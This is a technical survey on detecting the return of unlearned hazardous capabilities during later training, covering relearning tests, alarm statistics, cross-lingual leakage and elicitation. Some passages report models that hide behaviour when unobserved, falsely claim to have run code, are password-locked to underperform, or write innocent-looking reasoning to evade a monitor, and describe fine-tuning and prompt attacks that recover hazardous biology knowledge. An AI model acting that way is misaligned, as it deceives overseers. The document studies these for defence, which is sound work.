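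RMU models recovered well on the historical events even when unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%. In another experiment, Deeb and Roger built a model that hid the birth years of certain people but still gave those of others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden years from 35% to 83%. They caution that if a model hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. A failed recovery is therefore weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone than a successful recovery is that it remains.

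Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied the relearning test to Llama-3.1-8B. The model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity questions before unlearning, 28.7% after unlearning with RMU, and 54.6% after retraining. With the most resistant combination of methods they tried, retraining raised the score only from 25.9% to 31.6%, and general knowledge was almost unchanged.

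They explain the difference by the directions in which unlearning changes a model's activations. Most methods mainly change the few directions along which activations already vary most, and relearning reverses those changes first. In a simplified model of training, the share recovered along direction $k$ after $u$ steps is about

$$1-e^{-c\sigma_k^2u},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a tenth of the variance would take ten times as many steps to recover. If the strongest direction were half restored after 7 steps, this weaker one would need about 70, so a 32-step test would mostly miss it.

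### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) helps show whether a thorough search for revealing prompts could make fine-tuning unnecessary. It compares five ways of searching for prompts with six ways of changing the model's activations or weights, using 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned hazardous biology. The table shows the best version from some of the unlearning methods. Its last column is a separate score for written answers, with a floor of 10%.

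| Method | WMDP biology, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights | Quality of written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 78% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 68% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 76% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 76% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 12% |

The stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It did at least as well on 60 models when compared with a separate set of prompt attacks that the UK AI Safety Institute had kept private. The fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods.

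Che and colleagues separated their biology fine-tuning text from the tested facts less carefully than Deeb and Roger did, and had no clean reference, so some of the gain could be new learning. But a model is unlikely to learn enough new biology in one step to gain 25 points, so most of the gain probably came from knowledge that unlearning hadn't removed.

Only TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, withstood most of the fine-tuning, but it had ruined the model's ability to write. Ataee and Triantafillou likewise found that badly damaged models recovered little, so a relearning test also needs a general-ability score.

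Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was a weaker attack than fine-tuning on biology, but its success correlated with the success of the prompt attacks. A developer could include it as a second relearning test because it is closer to the main run and doesn't teach the model any target facts.

### Scoring the whole run

Two models can finish a relearning test with the same score after very different histories. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, point out that a model whose safeguards last 400 steps is much more resistant than one whose safeguards fail at step 50, even if both end in the same state. Their software therefore tests the model at intervals throughout fine-tuning and calculates the tamper resistance integral,

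$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\times\text{Capability}(t)\,dt.$$

Safety is the model's error rate on hazardous-biology questions, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying the two at each step prevents a model from scoring high by being safe at one step and capable at another. The published values are all below 1, so they appear to be averages over the run.

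Suppose a model's score is its general accuracy multiplied by one minus its hazardous accuracy. General accuracy stays at 60%, and hazardous accuracy jumps from 25% to 65% when the safeguards fail. Over 500 steps, a model whose safeguards fail at step 400 has an average score of 0.40, while one whose safeguards fail at step 50 averages 0.23, although both finish at 0.21.

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models every 100 steps and found that some partly recovered their safeguards or abilities before losing them again. TAR had the lowest score, 0.145, because the model had lost most of its general ability. Llama 3 with latent adversarial training, which trains a model while disturbing its activations, scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for a slightly newer Llama without the defence. That lead is too small to mean much, since halving the batch size changed the newer model's score by 0.022.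 The score also has no clean baseline, so a small model that never knew much biology scores as if it had resisted relearning it.

A 100-step interval is too long for many removals. Che and colleagues' models recovered within 16 steps, before TamperTest would have taken its first measurement after fine-tuning began. The software lets users choose shorter intervals. For monitoring, the number of steps to a fixed level is easier to interpret than an average, because the average mixes the timing of a recovery with its size. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a measure with a similar drawback, the sum of a model's errors over 100 epochs of relearning.

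### Identical behaviour, faster recovery

The strongest reason to run relearning tests comes from an experiment in which ordinary tests could not have helped. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's next-token probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero. The resulting model behaved almost exactly as if it had never learned Korean.

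When they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster at every learning rate they tried. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same clean reference, relearned Korean about as slowly as the clean reference, so the difference came from the bilingual model's old weights. They got the same result when the removed skill was multiplication and division and the retained skill was addition and subtraction.

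These models had about 100 million weights, and Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training data, a far larger share than a hazardous subject would have in a real model's data. Even so, the result shows a limit of behavioural monitoring. Answer probabilities can reveal changes that accuracy misses, but they could not have distinguished these two models. Lee and colleagues conclude that training a model's outputs is probably not enough for lasting removal. They propose training a new model, or a heavily damaged copy of the old one, to imitate the unlearned model.

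### Steps to recover as a series

A developer could run the same relearning test on every checkpoint and record the results as $U_0,U_1,\dots,U_n$, where $U_i$ is the number of training steps checkpoint $i$ needs to relearn the removed capability. A fall from 21 to 15 to 8 would suggest that ordinary training was undoing the removal. This fall could appear before test scores changed if the model had to cross some threshold before answering correctly.

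The raw step count needs a baseline because, as Deeb and Roger object, it cannot show by itself whether knowledge was hidden or absent. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an index for models retrained directly on the forgotten data. The index is the ratio of the unlearned model's relearning time to the clean reference's, and a value well below 1 suggests that information remains. When the test uses independent held-out facts, the clean reference should never reach the fixed level, so the developer would instead compare each checkpoint with $U_0$.

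A checkpoint might also relearn faster because it has become better at learning from short fine-tuning runs. The developer can check this by teaching each checkpoint facts invented for the test. If the time needed to learn these facts falls in the same proportion as the relearning time, the checkpoint has probably become better at learning in general.

No published study appears to have tracked, during later ordinary training, how many steps it takes to recover a deliberately removed capability, but two studies come close. In the grammar model that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned, relearning took longer from later checkpoints, which is the opposite of the change that would warn of a returning capability. The deleted rules' share of the output stayed near zero as relearning time rose, so relearning time can reveal a change that generated text does not show. The model's loss on the deleted rules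 was also rising, so the developer could have detected this particular change with less compute by measuring that loss.

In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented facts, such as which element belonged to an imaginary person or place. He then fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 other facts and ran relearning tests at ten checkpoints during this training. For comparison, he used matched versions of the model that had been trained on the same names and answers but never on the link between them.

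At step 100 of the later fine-tuning, the models had forgotten much of what they had learned, but they relearned the facts faster than the comparison models. The earlier learning saved about 0.7 of an update, or 18% of the roughly four updates needed to learn a new fact. By step 250, the models' preference for the right answers had partly returned without any practice on them. Their advantage over the comparison models had grown from about 0.4 to between 1.1 and 1.5 in log-odds. But the extra gain in the early steps of relearning was 0.177 at both checkpoints and stayed within 0.18 to 0.21 between them.

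That flat series would have given no warning of the partial return. But it measures the gain from each checkpoint's own starting point, so it leaves out any head start. The number of steps needed to reach a fixed level would include the head start and might have fallen. The model had also forgotten these facts through ordinary training, whereas a removed capability may have a block that later training can weaken. No one has tested whether $U_i$ falls before ordinary scores rise.

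Between relearning tests, a developer could use J-Access as a cheaper forecast, since it needs no fine-tuning.

### Learning rate, data and seed

A higher learning rate usually means fewer steps to recovery, so results are comparable across checkpoints only if every test uses the same rate. Zhou kept the rate constant and gave each test a new optimiser, the part of the training software that turns errors into weight updates, because a reused optimiser's record of earlier updates could have affected the result. If recovery takes only four steps, a lower rate would spread it over more steps and make small changes easier to measure.

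Testing a single learning rate may still miss a recovery. Deeb and Roger tried six rates, the highest 32 times the lowest, and reported the best result from six passes through the data. They needed a wider search to recover knowledge from a model that its developers had trained to resist fine-tuning. Taking the best of many results also favours lucky ones, so the same search should be run on the clean reference.

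The relearning data should stay fixed too, because recovery can depend on the form of the questions, as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found. If the developer rewrote the relearning examples halfway through the series, a fall in $U_i$ could come from the new wording. The main run could also lower $U_i$ by teaching the model the test's format, so a second version of the test in another format would help check for this.

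Random seeds add noise even when everything else stays the same. In Zhou's three runs, earlier learning saved 0.79, 0.78 and 0.51 of an update, and the 95% interval for the second run ran from −0.10 to 1.66. Zhou had planned to treat two models as equivalent if the distance between their answer probabilities was below 0.03. Models with the same history but different seeds were about 0.04 apart, so no pair could have met this threshold.

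A developer can repeat the test on the starting checkpoint with several seeds and several splits of the facts to see how much the results vary by chance, then set the alarm level outside that range. If those runs took between 18 and 25 steps, the developer would have reason to repeat the test after a later result of 17 steps, and to pause the main run after a result of 8. Each repeat requires another fine-tuning run.

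## How a return can be missed

Test scores vary by chance, so an alarm has to allow for some variation and will usually miss a real rise smaller than that allowance. For ordinary question-and-answer tests, a developer can calculate, before training begins, the smallest rise the alarm would reliably catch.

### Too few questions

Take the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP and a starting checkpoint that gets 30% of them right. If the questions are independent, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the score, is

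$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{1273}}=0.0128,$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. To have a 5% chance of firing when nothing has changed, an alarm must sit 1.645 standard errors above 30%, at 32.1%. A later checkpoint will exceed that line four times in five only if its true accuracy is another 0.842 standard errors higher. The smallest rise that the alarm catches 80% of the time is therefore

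$$(1.645+0.842)\times1.28=3.2\text{ points}.$$

With 100 free-response tasks and the same starting accuracy, the standard error is 4.6 points and the smallest detectable rise is about 11 points. With the 1,273 questions, the smallest detectable rise is 3.2 points if the test must catch 80% of returns, and 4.2 points if it must catch 95%.

This calculation treats 30% as the starting checkpoint's exact level, but that score has its own random error. If the developer compared the two scores as though they came from unrelated tests, the detectable rise would be 4.5 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the two models question by question. Questions that are hard for one checkpoint are usually hard for the other, so this cancels much of the error. For right-or-wrong answers and small changes, the standard error of the paired difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$,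 where $d$ is the share of questions that only one checkpoint gets right. The detectable rise is 2.2 points if $d$ is 10% and 3.1 points if $d$ is 20%.

Sampling several answers to each question also makes smaller differences detectable. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. For multiple-choice tests, the developer can remove the noise from sampling answers by scoring the probability the model assigns to the right option.

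Related questions increase the standard error, which makes a small rise harder to detect. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. If the overlap between WMDP questions doubled the standard error, the smallest detectable rise would go from 3.2 points to 6.4.

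In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured these limits on real models. The study covers behaviour changes, such as complying with harmful requests, but the statistics are the same. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest detectable change was about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and the behaviour. With 35 single questions, it was 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and only 2% to 16% from the automatic scorer, so adding questions would improve the test more than using a better scorer.

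Whenever a comparison finds no change, Kaplan also reports how large the true change could still be. In the WMDP example, a checkpoint that scores 31% would not set off an alarm, but its true rise could be as large as 3.1 points at the usual 95% confidence.

### Fifty tests in one run

A 5% chance of a false alarm is tolerable for a single test, but over 50 checkpoints with independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%. The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the tests, which leaves 0.1% for each and raises the alarm threshold to 3.09 standard errors.

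| Test | Detectable rise, one checkpoint | Detectable rise, each of 50 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1,273 questions | 3.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 free-response tasks | 11 points | 18 points |

The tests are rarely independent, because they usually share the same questions and starting score. If the starting checkpoint happened to score two points too low, every later checkpoint's gain would look two points too large. Testing the starting checkpoint several times reduces this risk. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test scores, also offers Holm's correction, which is slightly less strict than dividing the 5% equally among the tests.

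Either correction judges each checkpoint alone. A return usually lasts, so the developer can gain sensitivity by adding up weak evidence from several checkpoints. The standard way to do this is a running sum known as CUSUM, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write as a running product:

$$M_n=\frac{p_{\text{after}}(X_n)}{p_{\text{before}}(X_n)}\times\max\{M_{n-1},1\}.$$

$X_n$ is the score at checkpoint $n$. The fraction is the probability of that score after a return of a chosen size, divided by its probability without a return. High scores increase $M$ and low scores reduce it. The maximum prevents a long stretch without a return from offsetting the evidence of a later one.

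The alarm goes off when $M$ reaches a threshold $A$. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that the chance of a false alarm within $m$ tests is at most $m/A$ for a close variant of CUSUM that uses $M_{n-1}+1$ in place of the maximum. The variant is never smaller than CUSUM, so the limit also holds for CUSUM. A threshold of 1,000 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5% over 50 checkpoints.

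Suppose accuracy on the 1,273 questions rises by two points and stays there. A separate test at the 0.1% level has about a 6% chance of catching the rise at each checkpoint, and about a one-in-three chance over six. A running sum designed for a two-point rise would reach 1,000 after about six checkpoints on average. Shin and colleagues also give versions that work when the developer knows the range of possible scores but not their distribution.

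The gain depends on each test adding new evidence. If every checkpoint answers the same questions, a chance improvement on a few of them can persist, and the running sum will count it again each time. Drawing a new random sample from a larger pool at each checkpoint avoids much of this but loses some of the benefit of pairing.

The same problem arises within a single test if the developer checks the results as they come in and stops once they look significant. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value will eventually get a false alarm. Their always-valid tests treat the evidence as winnings from a series of bets that nobody can expect to profit from if nothing is wrong. If the tester stops when the winnings reach 20 times the stake, the false-alarm rate is at most 5%,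 no matter when that happens. In their experiments, 20 observations were sometimes enough to reach a conclusion, so the method is attractive for free-response tasks that need expert grading.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in the test

If a model fails all of 100 attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could be close to 3%, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 failures in a row. Low rates matter because users can retry. At a 3% success rate, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

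The same arithmetic limits what anyone can claim about the monitor. If the developer deliberately causes 20 returns and the monitor catches them all, it could still miss as many as 14% of such returns. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 5%, the monitor would have to catch 59 out of 59.

### Returns outside the tested area

Adding questions does not help if none of them cover the part of the subject that comes back. Suppose one-twentieth of the questions cover the returning sub-topic, and accuracy on them jumps from 30% to 80%. The overall score rises by only 2.5 points. The jump would be clear if those questions were scored separately, because the standard error for about 64 questions is 5.7 points. But tracking 20 sub-topics at 50 checkpoints involves 1,000 comparisons, and keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% increases the smallest detectable rise in each sub-topic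 to about 27 points. Sub-topic scores are therefore useful for detecting large local returns, while the overall score remains better for small, widespread ones. Similarly, in a preliminary run by Kaplan, the average over seven kinds of behaviour did not move even though two of them had clearly shifted.

Testing in only one language may also miss a capability that remains accessible in others. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts in one language, then unlearned them in that language until the models had lost about 95% of their access to the facts. They then measured the probability of the right answers across 174 combinations of language and script. After unlearning with RMU, only 18% of the other languages reached 90% removal, and the models kept 75% of their access in the worst one. With gradient difference, 71% reached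 90% removal, and the models kept 26% of their access in the worst one.

The effect of unlearning depended on script, even within one language. After unlearning with Hindi questions written in Latin letters, the probability of the right answer to one such question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

These percentages are relative to what the model had gained in each language, which was often little. Teaching the model a fact raised the probability of the right answer by 0.82 on average in the language it was taught in, but by only 0.09 when both the question and the answer were in another language. So even when most of the access in a language remains, it can be of very little use to a user.

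Other studies found smaller gaps. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), only 2.95% of plain questions in seven languages other than English drew out forgotten facts, compared with 73% to 84% of English prompts designed to extract them. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), rewording a question changed the rate at which the model revealed forgotten facts by no more than 3.7 percentage points. The results probably differ partly because the studies measured different things. Skow and colleagues supplied the right answer and calculated its probability, which can stay high even when the model would write something else. The other two studies scored the text that models wrote.

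*Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) reports that some facts that had become inaccessible in one language were still available in languages left out of the unlearning. The persistence score was 0.05 with English as the comparison language and as high as 0.20 with Bengali. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that forgetting spreads more easily between related languages than across scripts, and that unlearning in one language can affect a second even when unlearning in the second doesn't affect the first. According to *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, tests in a single language can overestimate how robust unlearning is.

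All of these studies tested models after unlearning, but none tracked the return of removed knowledge during later training. Their results suggest it is reasonable to test the starting checkpoint once in many languages and scripts, then monitor the few in which the most knowledge remains.

A developer can also miss a return by testing the model only with reasoning on. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions, 75% of them paired with harmful answers. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the resulting change in behavior. The model's tendency to seek unnecessary resources or influence differed from that of a model trained on correct answers by 1.2 points with reasoning on and 30.4 points with it off. On medical questions left out of the training, the model gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with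 it off.

After a capability has been removed, reasoning might help the model piece together facts that it could not give at once. Whether reasoning helps or hinders, a developer who tests only with it on or only with it off could miss a return that users would see in the other setting.

A return can also be missed if it begins and fades between two tests. If it lasts for 26 million tokens and tests are 131 million tokens apart, the chance that a test falls within it is about one in five.

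### Knowledge that the test does not draw out

A model may be able to do a task and still fail it in a test. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. If a test drew out the same share of the model's ability at every checkpoint, comparing checkpoints would still detect a return, but with less sensitivity. For example, a test that draws out half of the ability would register a ten-point rise as five points, and the WMDP alarm would reliably catch only rises of at least 6.4 points in real ability.

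The share can be quite small after unlearning, as Che and colleagues showed with their attacks on activations and weights. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, achieved large gains with prompts alone. They found which words in a question the original model had relied on, then added an instruction to focus on those words. This raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points on news articles and 15 on the Harry Potter books across six unlearning methods. On WMDP biology questions, accuracy after one version of NPO rose from 9% to 49%. Zhang and colleagues tried several sets of keywords for each question, so some of the gain on multiple-choice questions may come from repeated guessing. A developer who keeps the original model can use the same method on every checkpoint if the number of tries stays fixed.

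On practical tasks, a model's score can depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that organises its steps and gives it tools. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on general assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points between scaffolds, excluding attempts that a software fault may have spoiled. Counting those attempts as failures halves the gap to 14 points. One scaffold also had different tools, so the organisation of the steps cannot explain all of the difference. More capable models were not reliably less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. *Frontier Lag* (2026) recounts a similar finding by the evaluation group METR, that better elicitation can change a score more than a new version of the model does.

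Fine-tuning draws out more of a model's capabilities than prompting, but it can also teach the model new ones. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing and specialist data. The released model had scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it refused to answer them. After training, it did better than human experts on that set but remained worse than them at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the end of refusals and partly to new ability. Choosing the most common of many answers, which requires less compute than fine-tuning, did not improve results.

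*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* tests elicitation on models trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Simple prompting often failed to bring out their full ability, and the paper treats fine-tuning as the more robust approach. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls how well any method works in a given case "a messy empirical question".

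The amount of fine-tuning also matters. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer. For example, one model left out obvious risks and another did only part of its task. Each model had a matched control without the hidden behaviour. Ten prompt attacks, with 100 answers per model for each attack, produced the behaviour about equally often in the trained models and the controls.

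Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned all ten models on open examples of the behaviour but let only a small random share of the trainable weights change. When that share was 5%, the model with the hidden behaviour learned to show it faster than its control in every pair. The models learned nothing when too few weights could change, and the controls caught up when too many could.

A larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Training 5% of its adapter weights on examples of this behaviour produced 64% of the effect of training all the adapter weights. For two behaviours that never appeared in the model during an extensive search for prompts that would reveal them, training 5% of the weights produced 0% of the effect.

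These experiments concern habits the models could already perform, not removed knowledge, and Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. Still, a relearning test that trains every weight might hide a difference between two checkpoints in the same way, so the developer has reason to vary the number of trainable weights when designing the test.

An elicitation gap that changes during the run is the most awkward case for a monitor. If later training makes the model refuse more often, the score can stay flat while the knowledge returns. The score can also rise even though the knowledge has not returned, if training makes the model better at following the test's instructions. Counting refusals separately and including control questions, as in other behavioural tests, helps reveal both problems.

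### Runs selected because the alarm stayed silent

A monitor's miss rate holds only if its result does not influence which model the developer keeps. Suppose a training recipe always brings the capability back, and the monitor misses 20% of such returns at random. A developer who retrains with new random seeds until a model passes has a 67% chance of getting a passing model that still has the capability within five attempts, and an 89% chance within ten.

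Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest score can also hide a return. Suppose that 50 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 33%, three points above the starting level. If their errors are independent, the lowest of the 50 scores on the 1,273 questions would be about 30% on average. A developer who released that checkpoint would conclude that nothing had returned. The developer can avoid this by testing the chosen checkpoint once on a second set of questions that wasn't used to choose it.

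Training against the monitor is worse because it changes the model itself. When Song and colleagues penalised the J-Access signal, the signal fell, but later fine-tuning revived more of the facts. Kaplan describes a related experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model whenever a second model found evidence of misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The first model continued to misbehave but wrote reasoning that looked innocent. A developer can train against the monitor unintentionally, for example by adding unlearning steps whenever the alarm goes off and stopping as soon as the score drops. After that, the developer can no longer use the original test to tell whether the capability is gone.

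### Tests that miss the same returns

Running several kinds of test should reduce misses. If each of two tests misses 20% of returns and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. In general, the share that both miss is

$$q^2+\rho\,q(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the miss rate of each test and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, both tests miss 12% of returns, three times as many as under independence. At a correlation of 1, the second test adds nothing.

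Two tests are more likely to miss the same returns if they share a weakness. Suppose 10% of returns appear only in a language that neither test covers, and the tests err independently on the rest. If each test misses 20% of returns overall, the two together miss 11%. Adding more tests in the same languages could never bring that figure below 10%. Probes and behavioural tests may share such a gap if the developer builds both from the same list of questions.

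Che and colleagues provide some evidence on how much different tests overlap. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how much their 11 attacks raised unlearned models' biology scores, so the attacks gave largely overlapping information. The attacks split mainly into the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology text and all the others. A developer who already runs ordinary questions would therefore probably learn more by adding a relearning test on the target subject than by adding another set of prompts. The study measured gains from attacks on finished models, not misses during a training run, so its results can't be used to estimate the correlation in the formula.

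The developer also has to decide how many tests must agree. The table assumes two independent tests, each with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Rule | Returns missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either test sets off the alarm | 4% | 9.75% |
| Both tests must agree | 36% | 0.25% |

A developer could also keep one running statistic for test scores, one for answer probabilities and one for relearning steps, and set off the alarm when their average reaches 1,000. Shin and colleagues show that an average of several valid running statistics is itself valid, and the proof does not require the signals to be independent. If only one of the three rises, it has to reach about 3,000, which usually takes only slightly longer than reaching 1,000 because the statistic grows by multiplication. Averaging keeps false alarms under control, but correlated signals can still all fail to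 show the same return.

### False alarms that stop harmless runs

A more sensitive monitor also stops more harmless runs. Suppose a removed capability returns in 10 of every 100 runs, and the developer tests 50 checkpoints in each run at the uncorrected 5% level. About 83 of the 90 harmless runs will set off the alarm, so at most 11% of the runs with an alarm involve a return. If a correction limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% per run, and the monitor catches 80% of returns, there would be 8 true alarms and 4 or 5 false ones.

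Stopping every run that sets off the uncorrected alarm would still be worthwhile if missing a return were more than about eight times as bad as stopping a harmless run. For a capability that could help someone build a weapon, a developer may well accept that ratio. But people who see about eight false alarms for every true one are likely to start ignoring the alarms.

Some false alarms come from differences in how the developer runs the tests. Kaplan found that the unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, nearly as much as the smallest rise the 1,273 questions can detect. Retesting the starting checkpoint on the same server instance as each new checkpoint removes this source of error.

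Kaplan also checks the false-alarm rate directly by sampling every model's answers twice and comparing the two samples. On one set of questions, the samples differed significantly for 2 of 40 models, as expected at the 5% level. This check covers only random variation in the answers. To include the effects of harmless training, a developer would have to run the monitor on fine-tunes known not to restore the capability, such as harmless fine-tunes of a clean reference.

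Before stopping the run, the developer could confirm an alarm with a second test. The first alarm would be sensitive, set at the 5% level, and each checkpoint that triggered it would be retested with 1,273 new questions at the 2% level. A harmless checkpoint would trigger both alarms only 0.1% of the time, the same as under the corrected single test. The smallest rise the procedure detects 80% of the time would fall from 5.0 points to about 4.0. Over 50 harmless checkpoints, the developer would run the second test only two or three times.

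## Cost and schedule

Testing 50 checkpoints with multiple-choice questions adds less than 2% to the compute of a typical fine-tuning run. A thorough relearning test on each could take twice as much compute as the run itself. A developer therefore has to choose which signals to measure at every checkpoint and which to measure at only a few.

### An estimate for one run

Take the 250-million-token fine-tuning run by Jin and colleagues. Qwen3.5 uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for any one token. By the usual approximation, training takes 6 operations per active weight per token: 2 to compute the prediction and 4 to work out how the weights should change. Reading a token without training takes 2. The 1,273 biology questions in WMDP come to about 250,000 tokens at 200 tokens each, and a thorough relearning test might train on 10 million tokens. The totals are

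$$\begin{aligned}
\text{training run:}\quad & 6\times(3\times10^{9})\times(2.5\times10^{8})=4.5\times10^{18}\\
\text{question test:}\quad & 2\times(3\times10^{9})\times(2.5\times10^{5})=1.5\times10^{15}\\
\text{relearning test:}\quad & 6\times(3\times10^{9})\times10^{7}=1.8\times10^{17}
\end{aligned}$$

The question test takes about 0.03% of the run's compute. One relearning test takes 4%, so ten take 40%. These shares don't depend on the number of weights. For a run of $N$ tokens, reading $n$ tokens takes $n/3N$ of the run's compute, and training on $n$ tokens takes $n/N$.

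Relearning tests vary widely in size. Deeb and Roger's search, with 628 questions, six learning rates and six passes, would use about 4.5 million tokens at the same question length, or 1.8% of the run. Che and colleagues used at most 128 examples, which would use about 0.05% of the run even at 1,000 tokens each. Such a short test can detect shallow suppression. The 10 million tokens are enough to try several learning rates and seeds.

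In a continued-pretraining run of 50 billion tokens, ten relearning tests would add an overhead of only 0.2%. The overhead is this low because the tests are infrequent. Testing every 25 million tokens would require 2,000 tests and bring the overhead back to 40%.

Agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools, use far more compute than questions. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that agentic coding uses about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning task, mostly because the model keeps rereading its growing history. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents, used roughly 100 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens per model for about 1,000 attempts. At 2 operations per active weight per token, that is 20% of the compute for the fine-tuning run, or 0.1% of the compute for the 50-billion-token run. Storing the results of earlier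 steps would reduce the rereading. But models write tokens one at a time, so generating them takes longer than the operation count suggests.

The table gives the resources needed for one measurement at one checkpoint. The figures for probes and similarity measures are based on 2,000 inputs of 100 tokens each, with activations saved at one token in each of 48 layers. Expert marking takes ten minutes per answer. The other staff-time entries are rough judgements.

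| Signal | Compute, as a share of the run | Data needed | Storage | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, with answer probabilities | 0.03% | 1,273 questions with answers | Scores only | Little, once the test exists |
| Written answers | 0.01% | 100 questions and a marking guide | The answers | 17 hours of expert marking |
| Invented stand-in topic | 0.01% | Documents planted before the removal | Scores only | Much before training, little after |
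| Refitted probe | 0.03% | 2,000 labelled examples | 0.4 GB | Moderate, mostly checking controls |
| CKA or RankMe | 0.03% | Matched inputs, no labels | 0.4 GB per model | Moderate |
| Activation differences, using an existing SAE | Under 0.001% | 10 to 30 prompts, no labels | Very little | Moderate, to interpret features |
| New crosscoder, as in MNEME | 53%, before training the crosscoder | 200 million tokens of general text | 1.6 TB for one layer, if saved | High |
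| Relearning test | 4% | Independent facts for training and testing | Temporary 70 GB copy | Moderate |
| 1,000 agent attempts | 20% | Tasks with automatic scoring | Logs | High, to build and repair the tasks |

### Measured costs

Billa timed five measures on his smallest transformer, which has 405,000 weights. One is RankMe, and the other four describe the gradients (the weight changes computed during training) or the shape of the loss around the current weights. The last column covers the hard tasks this model learned.

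| Measure | Time per checkpoint | Usefulness as an early sign |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 1 second | Clear change before learning in 8 of 8 cases |
| Sharpest curvature of the loss | 1 second per task | Change before learning in 8 of 8 cases, but very noisy |
| Variety of gradients across batches | 6 seconds | Change before learning in 8 of 8 cases, but noisy |
| Local learning coefficient (complexity of the loss nearby) | 11 seconds | No distinct change |
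| Variety of gradients across single examples | 85 seconds | Change before learning in 3 of 8 cases |

The measure that took the most compute was one of the least useful. It would also scale badly, because it needs a separate gradient for each of 200 examples, and in a 35-billion-weight model each gradient is as large as a checkpoint. RankMe needs only a forward pass on each example.

Verma (2026) gives a more realistic figure in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs on models with 4 to 32 billion weights. Verma's measurements of the models' internals added about 9% to the cost of a full run, far more than the operation count for reading a few thousand prompts would suggest. Operation counts leave out the time spent loading data, pausing training and writing results, so a developer should time the whole monitor on a few steps before settling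 on a schedule.

Every 25 to 50 steps, Verma ran a fixed batch of neutral text through the model and compared its next-token probabilities with those of a reference model, such as the base model:

$$\text{KL}=\sum_v p_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v)}{p_{\text{now}}(v)},$$

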